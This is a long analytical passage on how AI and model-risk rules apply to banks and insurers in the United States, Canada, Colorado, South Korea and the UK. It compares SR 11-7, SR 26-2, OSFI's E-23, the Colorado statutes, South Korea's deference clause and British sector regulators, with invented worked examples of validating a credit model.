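The Treasury's releases, the Cyber Risk Institute's reply and the guides by KPMG and FTI do not report how many firms have adopted the framework. Lawyers have so far published mostly predictions. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) classes the framework as soft law, which creates no new legal duties, but predicts that it will become a reference for examinations, internal audits and vendor contracts.

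Lowenstein goes further and expects examiners to use the objectives much as they already use spreadsheets of security controls, asking who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. It adds that state regulators look to guidance like this even when federal oversight is lighter. If examiners do this, a bank could face questions about a voluntary framework without gaining any legal protection from following it.

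Lowenstein's best practical argument for the records, which doesn't depend on examiners, is that they would help a bank replace a model it had to destroy. Regulators can order a company to destroy a model trained on improperly obtained data. If the Ohio bank had recorded where each set of loan data came from, it could remove the improperly obtained set and retrain a simple credit model within days. Otherwise, it might have to stop using the model while it worked out which data were clean.

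The financial industry had already adapted a general framework for cybersecurity. NIST published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, and in 2018 the same coordinating council released a profile of it for financial firms, which the Cyber Risk Institute now maintains. That profile also has four levels, but they depend on how much a firm's failure would damage the wider economy. A small bank therefore gets a shorter list however advanced its computers are. Unfortunately, the AI framework dropped this feature, which would have dealt with the Ohio bank's problem.

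The cybersecurity profile gained some official standing over time. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which federal bank regulators set common examination standards, retired its own cybersecurity assessment tool in August 2025. It suggested that banks look at NIST's framework and at industry resources, including the institute's profile, without endorsing any one of them. This is evidence for Lowenstein's prediction, although the profile took about seven years to gain this recognition and regulators did not make it compulsory.

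It is much less clear how many firms use the profile. The institute told the Financial Stability Board that its AI framework is already mapped to the profile, so firms can extend their existing assessments, but it did not say how many firms use either one.

The federal government knew little about how widely other industries had adopted the underlying framework, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In February 2022, eight years after NIST published it, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the 16 sectors that the United States treats as critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and finance. The agencies responsible for 3 sectors had determined how far their sector had adopted the framework. Those responsible for another 4 had taken first steps, and those responsible for the other 9 had not begun.

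These findings are nearly five years old and concern what agencies knew, so the low numbers don't mean that few companies used the framework. They show that a government can promote a voluntary framework for years without learning whether anyone follows it. An earlier GAO report, from 2018, listed limited resources and a lack of skilled staff among the obstacles to adoption, and both apply to a community bank facing 126 objectives.

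The Treasury could avoid repeating this, since it is the lead agency for the financial sector and the questionnaire already sorts firms into stages. A short yearly survey of each bank's stage, and how many of that stage's objectives it has met, would give a better picture of adoption than there was for most of those 16 sectors in 2022.

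## Bank model-risk guidance in the United States and Canada: rules that stand alone

American bank supervisors had guidance on quantitative models long before the industry wrote its 230 control objectives, and they did not base it on any AI framework. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011 in a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017. All three agencies replaced it in April 2026 but kept its main ideas.

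### Models, challenge and the inventory

The 2011 text, which the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces with small changes, defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be partly or wholly expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. So a spreadsheet an employee built to forecast losses can be a model, and the guidance warns that such home-made tools are especially prone to errors.

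A model can do damage because it is wrong or because people misuse it. If a bank builds an accurate credit model from homeowners' records and then applies it to students, the bank will make bad loans even though the model has no error that a programmer could fix.

The guidance relies on "effective challenge" to catch both problems. Knowledgeable people with no stake in a model should examine it critically and be able to get it changed. They need incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, and a junior reviewer whose reports go unread has no influence. The guidance also notes that people who use a model seldom question results that suit them. A lending manager with a sales target will complain about a model that rejects too many applicants, but probably not about one that approves too many.

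Banks should also keep an inventory of all their models, including those in development and those recently retired. The inventory records each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, who is responsible for it, and when it was last validated. One reason for a firm-wide list is that models can fail together. If a bank's credit, pricing and capital models use the same unemployment forecast, an error in the forecast will distort all three.

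### Validating a credit model

Suppose the Ohio bank wants to replace its old scoring formula with a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of decision trees. A validator who did not help build the model checks it in the three ways the 2011 guidance sets out. The figures are invented.

1. **Conceptual soundness.** The validator reviews the design and the data. The developers used loans made in the bank's branches, but the bank plans to lend online in other states, so the data may not represent the new customers. She also raises one applicant's debts by $100 to see what happens. If the estimated probability of default jumps from 6 to 15 per cent, the model is unstable.
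2. **Ongoing monitoring.** After launch, she checks that the data feeding the model are still accurate and compares its scores with those of a credit bureau. She also looks at overrides, the cases in which loan officers went against the model.
3. **Outcomes analysis.** She compares the predictions with what borrowers did. The model predicted that 200 of 5,000 borrowers would default within two years, and 260 did.

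If defaults were independent of one another, chance would usually keep the total between about 173 and 227. But one factory closure can cause many borrowers to default, so the true range is wider, and 260 is a reason to investigate. The validator sorts the borrowers into five equal groups, from lowest to highest predicted risk, and finds 8, 17, 35, 60 and 140 defaults. The model still ranks borrowers correctly but underestimates how many will default. The bank may only need to raise its estimates, which is much cheaper than building a new model.

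This test takes two years, so the guidance also recommends early warnings, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. It also recommends reviewing every model at least once a year.

Almost none of this work requires a formula that people can read. A validator can change an input, compare scores and count defaults whether the model has three variables or three thousand, so guidance written for traditional statistics transferred well to machine learning. It transferred less well on conceptual soundness. The 2011 guidance calls for published research and sound industry practice to support a model's theory and logic, but hundreds of decision trees fitted to past loans provide little theory of why people default.

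Validation also misses people whom the model wrongly rejects, as described earlier for European banks, because they leave no repayment record. Overrides, in which loan officers approve applicants the model rejected, help a little. Suppose officers approved 300 such applicants and only 9 (3 per cent) defaulted, compared with 5.2 per cent of the borrowers above. The model would clearly be too strict with some people. But the officers picked the most promising of the rejected applicants, so their default rate is a poor guide to the others. The three checks also do not require the validator to examine whether the rejected applicants mostly come from one ethnic group, which in the United States is left to fair-lending law.

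### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's new guidance, SR 26-2, is dated 17 April 2026. Its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The guidance itself, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much looser than the old text.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
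|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | In the FDIC's version, generally $1 billion in assets or more | Mostly banks with over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that meets the definition | Only "complex" methods, not simple arithmetic or rule-based software without a statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss | Adverse financial consequences |
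| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes justify |
| Independence | Validators should generally have no stake in the result | Reviewers need enough independence to be objective, and the bank's organisational structure matters less |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

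Some of these changes are improvements. The new text says that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating a theory, which suits the decision trees. A yearly review can also be too frequent for a stable model that affects few loans and not frequent enough for one that the bank retrains every month.

The change in how the guidance treats size matters more to the Ohio bank. If it has $8 billion in assets, the agencies now consider its ordinary risk management sufficient, unless its models are unusually numerous or complex or it does business beyond traditional community banking. A bank with one machine-learning credit model could argue either way about whether these exceptions apply. The sector's own guidance may therefore add little on a model that decides thousands of loan applications, because the bank is small.

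Even for a large bank, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model can't criticise the bank for departing from the guidance, but could act if the model had led to unsafe lending.

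The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew four older documents. One was the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. The new guidance covers models in general and has no section on credit scoring. The regulator therefore removed some of the field-specific detail that is supposed to be the main strength of a standalone code.

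*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the old guidance was designed to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. This reading seems fair, since the new guidance calls continued use of models "essential" to banks' competitiveness.

### Generative and agentic AI

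A footnote to the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, so the Ohio bank's decision trees count as a model.

A single loan decision can involve both a model that the guidance covers and an AI agent that it doesn't. Suppose the bank uses the credit-scoring formula from the earlier European example, which works from debts, income and missed payments. An applicant owes $25,000, earns $50,000 and has never missed a payment, so the formula gives a probability of default of about 12 per cent. The bank then buys an AI agent that reads applicants' bank statements and fills in their income. The agent counts a $50,000 transfer from the applicant's savings as salary and enters $100,000, and the probability falls to about 8 per cent. The formula calculated correctly, but from the wrong income. A careful validator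 might find the mistake while checking the formula's inputs, but the guidance doesn't cover the agent that made it.

The bank has to rely on its own risk management and governance for the agent, as the footnote recommends, and on laws that apply regardless of the technology, such as the requirement to give rejected applicants reasons. It can also choose to adopt the 230 control objectives. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out most of the concerns about AI themselves. The article cites a finding that lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. That figure is a weak measure of the danger to banks, because it covers the whole economy and starts the year before ChatGPT appeared.

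A general law with a broad definition of AI can cover a new kind of system as soon as someone uses it for a listed purpose, but a sector code covers only what its writers include. The American banking agencies chose to leave out the fastest-growing kind of AI, and there is no federal AI law to cover it instead. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

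But sector regulators can also react quickly. On 4 November, less than seven months after the exclusion, the OCC issued a guide for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, and the guide covers the same technologies as before. It has sixteen components, including human control, testing, vendors and recovery from failures, and the OCC expects to update it regularly. The AI Act's requirements for credit scoring don't start until December 2027.

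The guide bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the system is. In one of its examples, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible, and it reveals a weakness in the April guidance, whose definition of a model would exclude much simple rule-based software whether or not anyone called it AI.

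Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that examiners may adapt model validation to these systems because a system may answer the same question differently each time and its vendor may update it continuously. For instance, the Ohio bank could have staff read 500 bank statements, compare their figures with the agent's, and repeat this after every update.

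Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the guide to assess their own AI. Any well-advised bank will read it anyway, since it lists what examiners may look at. This is awkward because examiners have sixteen headings to work from, but banks have no agreed standard to meet. When the three agencies issued the April guidance, they also announced plans for a public request for information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to such a standard.

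### Canada without its general AI law

Canada came close to having both a general AI law and a sector code. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. It defined harm as physical or psychological injury, damage to property or economic loss suffered by an individual. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, later finalised its guideline on model risk.

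OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks, insurers, trust companies and the branches of foreign banks. It revises a 2017 text for deposit-taking institutions, and OSFI published a draft in November 2023, while the bill was still before Parliament, so the guideline wasn't a response to the bill's failure.

E-23 takes the opposite approach to generative AI from the American guidance. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, and covers techniques that process input data to generate "results", which needn't be numbers. According to OSFI's letter on the guideline, firms asked for a narrower definition, and some asked whether low-risk uses such as summarising documents with ChatGPT could be exempt from the strictest requirements. OSFI kept the broad definition and told firms to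 rate each use by its risk. Models with negligible risk can be left out of the inventory and are exempt from most of the controls. Under E-23, the Ohio bank's statement-reading agent would count as a model, and its autonomy and effect on customers would both raise its risk rating.

E-23 weakens the American agencies' reason for the exclusion, which is that the technology is changing fast. That is a good argument against detailed rules, but E-23 consists mostly of principles, which OSFI holds don't vary with the kind of algorithm.

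The burden falls on the firms, particularly for software they don't control. They asked for permission to validate a vendor's updates after deployment. OSFI added no grace period, although a firm may write an exceptions policy for limited uses. If a vendor refuses to share documentation, the firm still has to obtain enough to manage the risk. A firm whose model keeps learning must decide for itself when the model has changed enough to need a new approval, and it has an interest in setting that threshold high.

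Only part of the lapsed bill's ground falls within E-23.

| Situation in Canada | The lapsed bill | E-23 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit model underestimates losses | Not its main concern | Yes |
| The same model wrongly rejects people because of their ethnic origin | Yes, if the system counted as high-impact | Yes, but mainly as a risk to the bank |
| A shop chain's software unfairly filters out job applicants | Yes, on the same condition | No |
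| A lender outside federal supervision uses a biased credit model | Yes, on the same condition | No |

Under E-23, model owners should consider whether a model could produce biased outcomes, social harm or privacy risks, and the data should represent the people the model is for. But the guideline defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact on the institution, and it links unfair results to reputational damage. If a Toronto bank's model wrongly rejects 200 good applicants, and each pays another lender $1,500 more in interest, the applicants lose $300,000 in total. The bank loses some profit, and possibly some of its reputation if the press reports the errors, so it could follow E-23 carefully and still rate the problem as minor.

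OSFI also removed an explicit reference to downstream risks from the final text, so each institution must judge how far to trace a model's effects. OSFI's *Backgrounder* does list consumer protection among the things model risk can affect. Rejected applicants would still need human rights, privacy or consumer law to get a remedy, and those laws more often apply after the harm than before it.

Etemad's voluntary Canadian adaptation of NIST's framework is meant to fill the gap that the lapse left outside finance. A bank's E-23 inventory could include its recruitment software, but no equivalent federal AI rule would apply to the same software at a supermarket.

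### Evidence that banks comply

Supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so outsiders mainly see which questions supervisors ask. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that American regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described growing efforts to contain the risks. Neither report is evidence that banks validate their models well.

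State supervisors may matter more to smaller banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Most of those banks are far below the $30 billion mark in the federal guidance, so a state examiner's questions could be the most detailed they get about AI.

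Enforcement is harder to judge. The 2011 text described many of its recommendations as common industry practice, but this was the supervisors' own impression, not a survey result. Under the 2026 text, examiners can no longer criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, so even a full record of supervisory criticism would reveal little about compliance. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's most senior Democrat wants regulators to drop other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, since these could obstruct the oversight of AI risks.

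Canadian firms have until May 2027 to comply with OSFI's model-risk guideline. They told OSFI that the twelve months it first proposed were too short and asked for three years, although many said they had already started making the changes in the draft.

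## Colorado and South Korea: general laws that defer to sector rules

Some firms covered by a general AI law usually already answer to a sector regulator. A legislature can avoid regulating them twice by deferring to the sector's rules. Colorado did this in 2024, then repealed its law before it applied to anyone. South Korea's general law, which has applied since 22 January 2026, also has a deference clause.

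### The 2024 Colorado act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with one harm, "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. It classed an AI system as high-risk if the system made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about education, work, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

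Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from this discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell people before using a system to help make decisions about them. A deployer that discovered a system had discriminated had 90 days to inform the state's attorney general.

The Ohio bank would have had these duties if it had used its credit model on Colorado residents. But the act let several kinds of firm avoid some or all of the work.

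| Who | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, and developers of the AI they use | The state's insurance algorithm law applies to them | Full compliance with the act |
| Banks and credit unions | Supervisors examine them under published rules on high-risk AI that are at least as strict as the act and require regular audits for discrimination | Full compliance with the act |
| Any firm sued by the attorney general | It found and fixed the violation itself, and otherwise follows the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework | A defence in that case |

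An insurer only had to show that the insurance law applied to it, while a bank had to prove that its supervisors' rules were as strict as the act. I doubt that the federal model-risk guidance would have been enough, since it sets no enforceable standards and doesn't require audits for discrimination. Fair-lending law forbids the discrimination, but the bank would still have needed a published rule requiring it to audit its AI systems regularly.

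The defence for firms that followed a framework was available only to those that also found and fixed their own violations. The act named the NIST framework and the ISO standard as alternatives for a risk management programme, but joined them with "and" in the defence. A firm that had adopted only NIST's framework could therefore have had an acceptable programme and no clear defence.

Dhiman cites the Colorado defence as a case of a state giving the two frameworks legal weight. The act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, so any revision would have changed the defence without a vote in Colorado. The current revision is due to remove diversity language, so a Colorado firm accused of discrimination could have based its defence on a text that covered the subject less fully.

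### The insurance law and its missing test

Colorado's insurance algorithm law, SB 21-169, is three years older than the general act. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), it forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly on nine grounds, including race, religion, sex and disability, or to use outside data, algorithms or predictive models that have this effect. The insurance commissioner must write rules for each type of insurance on how insurers can show that they have tested for discrimination.

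The main rule so far is the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). It first applied to life insurers in November 2023, and the Division extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. It covers models that use "external consumer data", such as credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education and, for car insurers, data on how someone drives. The insurer's board must oversee these models. The insurer must keep an inventory of them, monitor them for declining accuracy, take responsibility for its vendors and report to the Division every year. An officer must attest that the company complies or submit a plan to correct the problem. Penalties include loss of the insurer's licence.

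In some ways the regulation is tougher than the general act, which didn't require board oversight, but it is weaker on what customers learn. Suppose a car insurer turns down a Denver driver because of a model that uses her credit score.

| What the driver gets | General act of 2024 | Insurance regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The principal reasons, and how far and in what way the AI contributed | Information she needs "to take meaningful action" |
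| Data | The type and source of the data | Not specified |
| Correction | A chance to correct wrong personal data | Not specified |
| Appeal | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | A process for complaints and inquiries |

A generous insurer might give her everything in the middle column, while another could tell her to check her credit report and argue that this was enough. The rule for health insurance is firmer. A health-care provider acting for the insurer must take final responsibility for using these models to refuse or change a request for treatment.

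The larger gap is that the regulation requires controls designed to detect unfair discrimination only by race, although the 2021 law lists nine grounds. The regulation also relies on testing requirements that the Division has not yet adopted.

The Division did publish a draft for life insurance in September 2023, which Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) describes as the second regulation under the 2021 law. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* has sections on estimating applicants' race and ethnicity, testing approval decisions, testing premiums and testing individual variables. With invented figures, such tests might work like this:

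1. **Estimating race.** The insurer doesn't know its applicants' race, so it estimates it. It identifies 1,000 applicants as probably white and 1,000 as probably Black.
2. **Approvals.** The model approves 900 of the first group and 800 of the second, a gap of 10 percentage points.
3. **Premiums.** Among the people it approves, the insurer compares what the two groups pay for the same cover.
4. **Variables.** The insurer removes home ownership from the model and runs it again. The model now approves 890 and 870, so the gap falls to 2 points, and home ownership caused most of it.

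The insurer would then need to know whether a 2-point gap is acceptable, and whether it may keep home ownership in the model if that variable predicts deaths well. Only a testing rule can settle these questions for all insurers. Without one, each company can pick its own method and threshold, or skip the test.

Before their first full reports were due in December 2024, life insurers asked the Colorado Division of Insurance how to describe tests that it hadn't defined, according to the Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*. The Division waived that part of the report. On 10 June 2026, almost five years after the governor signed the law, the Division reissued the bulletin with the waiver also covering car and health insurers until it adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

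So the 2024 act would have treated insurers as fully compliant with a law against algorithmic discrimination, although their sector had no working test for such discrimination. The 2021 law applies to home insurers but the regulation doesn't, so they could probably have claimed full compliance without even the governance duties that life insurers have.

### Two years of delay and a quick repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the general act in May 2024 "with reservations". He warned that its compliance regime was complex and that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The act was due to apply from 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and lawmakers instead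 postponed it to 30 June 2026.

Technology companies pushed to change the act, arguing that it would be costly and would make firms avoid Colorado, while consumer groups wanted to keep strong rules, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own requirements added to the pressure for change, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and on 27 April 2026 the court blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general, Phillip Weiser, also confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

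A work group convened by the governor had prepared the replacement bill. Senators introduced it on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate's final vote was 34 to 1, and the House passed it by 57 to 6. These margins don't mean that consumer groups got what they wanted, because with the old act blocked in court, they were probably choosing between a narrower law and no law.

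### What the 2026 law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that xAI's court case could delay that date. The law covers "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. Unlike the law it replaced, it does not list legal services.

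Developers must give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, training data, known limits and proper use. Deployers must post a notice that they use such systems. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The person can ask which kinds of data the deployer used, correct false data and request a review by a trained human with the authority to overturn the decision. The deployer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

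The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the yearly impact assessment. It divides liability between developer and deployer according to their share of the fault, and ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies. But the new law does not require deployers to look for discrimination. A bank could tell every rejected applicant about its model, as the law requires, and never compare rejection rates between groups.

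The sector clauses also changed.

| Sector | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Fully compliant if the insurance algorithm law applies to them | Compliant "in the practice of insurance" on the same condition, but not when they hire staff |
| Banks | Fully compliant if their supervisors' rules are as strict | No general clause, but a federal credit notice counts if it also contains what the state requires |
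| Hospitals and others under the federal health privacy law | Exempt for certain recommendations that a professional must act on | Exempt from most of the law, except when they hire staff, but they must give patients a general notice |
| Medical devices | Exempt if a federal agency such as the FDA has authorised them | Exempt if the FDA oversees them |
| Schools and colleges | No special clause | Existing procedures for student records can meet the notice and review duties |

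The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the protections for insurers, creditors, health bodies and others as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. That is fair for hospitals and schools but misleading for insurers, whose original clause was broader than the new one. Banks lost a clause that would have treated them as fully compliant but would have been hard to use, and gained a narrower, usable one. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the defence for firms that follow NIST's framework and the relief for companies with fewer than fifty employees were also removed.

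The repeal left the insurance rules almost unchanged. Regulation 10-1-1 still applies and is the only one of the three measures that has bound any company so far. The new law added one paragraph to the 2021 insurance law to let the commissioner write or update rules on notices to consumers.

Lawmakers needed that paragraph because the general law is now mainly about notices, which the insurance regulation hardly covers. But the paragraph allows the commissioner to write the rules without requiring it. From January, someone whose bank turns down a loan application will have a right under the new law to a description of the technology's role within thirty days, but someone who is turned down for life insurance will not, unless the commissioner acts or another law provides something similar.

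### South Korea's clause on equivalent measures

South Korea's AI Basic Act classifies AI as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including hiring, loan screening and medical devices. The Digital Medical Products Act, a sector law in force since January 2025, also covers companies that sell AI tumour detectors there. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for the AI Basic Act, and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety administers the sector law.

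Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires providers of high-impact AI to have plans for managing risk, protecting users, and explaining results as far as is technically feasible. They must also arrange human supervision and document what they have done. Under the article's third paragraph, a company that has taken equivalent measures under another law, as set out in a presidential decree, counts as having met these requirements.

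South Korea's clause differs from Colorado's treatment of insurers because the company must have taken the measures, and being subject to the Digital Medical Products Act isn't enough. The clause covers only the measures in Article 34, and other duties remain.

| Duty under the AI Basic Act | Can measures under the device law count? |
|---|---|
| Risk management, explanation, user protection, human supervision and records (Article 34) | Yes, if they are equivalent under the decree |
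| Telling users in advance that the product relies on high-impact or generative AI (Article 31) | Not through this clause |
| Checking beforehand whether the AI is high-impact (Article 33) | Not through this clause |
| Trying to assess the effect on people's basic rights (Article 35) | Not through this clause, though this is only a duty to make an effort |

Article 5 defers to other laws more generally, giving their special provisions precedence over the AI Basic Act. A device maker could try to use it to avoid one of the remaining duties, but would first have to find a provision in device law on the same subject.

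Risk management and records should be the easiest measures to match, since no company gets a cancer detector approved without them. Explanation is harder to match, because a device maker tells radiologists how accurate the software is and when not to rely on it, while Article 34 also covers the main criteria behind a particular result. If the government accepted the device maker's information as equivalent, the radiologist would lose those criteria, which the general law was meant to provide.

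In either case, patients may not learn that software read their scans. The act distinguishes users, who receive the AI product or service, from people affected by it. The hospital or the radiologist is probably the user of the tumour detector, so the company could meet its duty to give notice without telling the patient.

South Korea's government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Companies therefore have little reason yet to test in court what counts as equivalent.

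### Who decides that two rules are equivalent

Deference saves work only if a firm knows in advance that it qualifies, so it matters who makes the decision and when.

Colorado's legislature decided in 2024 that insurers' sector rules were strict enough to stand in for the act's, and it named the insurance law in the act. This gave insurers certainty, but the legislature was relying on rules that the Division of Insurance hadn't finished and still hasn't. The act left banks to decide for themselves whether their supervisors' rules were as strict as its own. A bank that decided they were could have skipped the impact assessments, but it would have had to hope that the attorney general agreed. A cautious bank would have done the assessments anyway, so the exemption would have saved it no work.

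South Korea's executive decides in advance, by decree, when to defer to sector rules, and the EU's new equivalence test for medical devices is similar. A ministry can compare the two sets of rules measure by measure and reverse its decision if the sector rule gets weaker. This approach seems better than either of Colorado's, provided that the ministry has people who understand both laws. Colorado's budget suggests that such people can be scarce. For the first year of the 2026 law, the state gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work needed 0.4 of a full-time post.

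Comparing the harms each rule covers matters as much as choosing who judges. Colorado's general act covered discrimination on at least twelve grounds, while the insurance regulation requires checks for only one, race. Some of the difference is reasonable, since life insurers have to charge older people more and the act covered only unlawful discrimination. But nothing about insurance explains why a company should check its models for discrimination by race and not by disability, which the 2021 law also covers.

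The credit clause in the 2026 law avoids most of these problems. Suppose the Ohio bank rejects an applicant in Colorado. The bank can add to the letter of reasons required by federal law that an automated system materially influenced the decision, and explain how to get more information, correct the data or ask for a human review. One letter then satisfies both laws, and the applicant loses nothing. This saves the bank only a little work, because it still has to read both laws and write the extra sentences, but nobody has to judge whether federal credit law as a whole is as good as Colorado's.

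Legislators who want to exempt a whole sector could at least delay the exemption until the sector's own rules take effect. Colorado's life insurers would then have had to carry out the general act's impact assessments until the Division adopted its tests, giving both the insurers and the Division a reason to finish the tests.

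## The United Kingdom: common principles applied by sector regulators

Colorado and South Korea passed general AI laws and then had to decide when sector rules could replace them. Britain has so far done without the general law. In the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out five principles and asked the existing regulators to apply them, each in its own field:

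1. Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and the people responsible should keep managing the risks.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn enough about how a system works and when organisations use it.
3. Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
4. Accountability and governance: someone should answer for what a system does.
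5. Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The principles are not statutory, so a regulator that ignores them breaks no law, and its own statute takes precedence if the two conflict. The government said it would consider giving regulators a duty to "have regard" to the principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) objected that a regulator could meet this duty just by stating that it had considered them, and asked for reports to Parliament on progress against set targets. Some regulators had already warned the government that they might lack the legal basis to consider the principles at all.

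Ministers also planned a central team to look for new risks and for gaps between regulators, but it wouldn't be an AI regulator. Computer Weekly reported that legislation might follow "when parliamentary time allows".

### What fairness means to three regulators

*Emerging Themes in Financial Regulation*, by the law firm BCLP, reports that in early 2024 the government decided against legislation for the time being and asked the main regulators to publish their approaches by 30 April. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, replied on 22 April.

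The FCA's *AI Update* lists the FCA's existing rules under each of the government's principles and adds no new ones. The principles therefore only organise requirements that come from financial law, which makes British financial regulation much closer to a standalone code than the government's emphasis on common principles suggests.

Suppose a bank, a hospital and a broadcaster all buy the same speech-recognition software, which mishears 4 per cent of words from most speakers but 12 per cent from people with strong Glasgow accents.

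For the bank, fairness mainly means the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and give customers support that meets their needs. If the bank's phone system keeps misunderstanding Glaswegians, the bank probably has to offer them a person to talk to. It doesn't have to fix the software, as long as those customers get decent service.

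The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025. The commission wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. On that view, the accent problem is a product defect that the manufacturer would have to measure and that better phone support wouldn't fix. But the MHRA doesn't regulate software that only transcribes consultations or drafts letters, so the hospital's version may not have to meet this requirement at all, even though a misheard symptom can still end up in the patient's record.

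The government also addressed Ofcom, the communications regulator, as the British lawyer Wilkins points out. In broadcasting, fairness has an older and narrower meaning. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires broadcasters to avoid treating people or organisations unfairly in their programmes. A Glaswegian guest who is misquoted because a producer relied on the software's transcript could complain under this rule, but a Glaswegian viewer whose speech the channel's phone line can't recognise could not.

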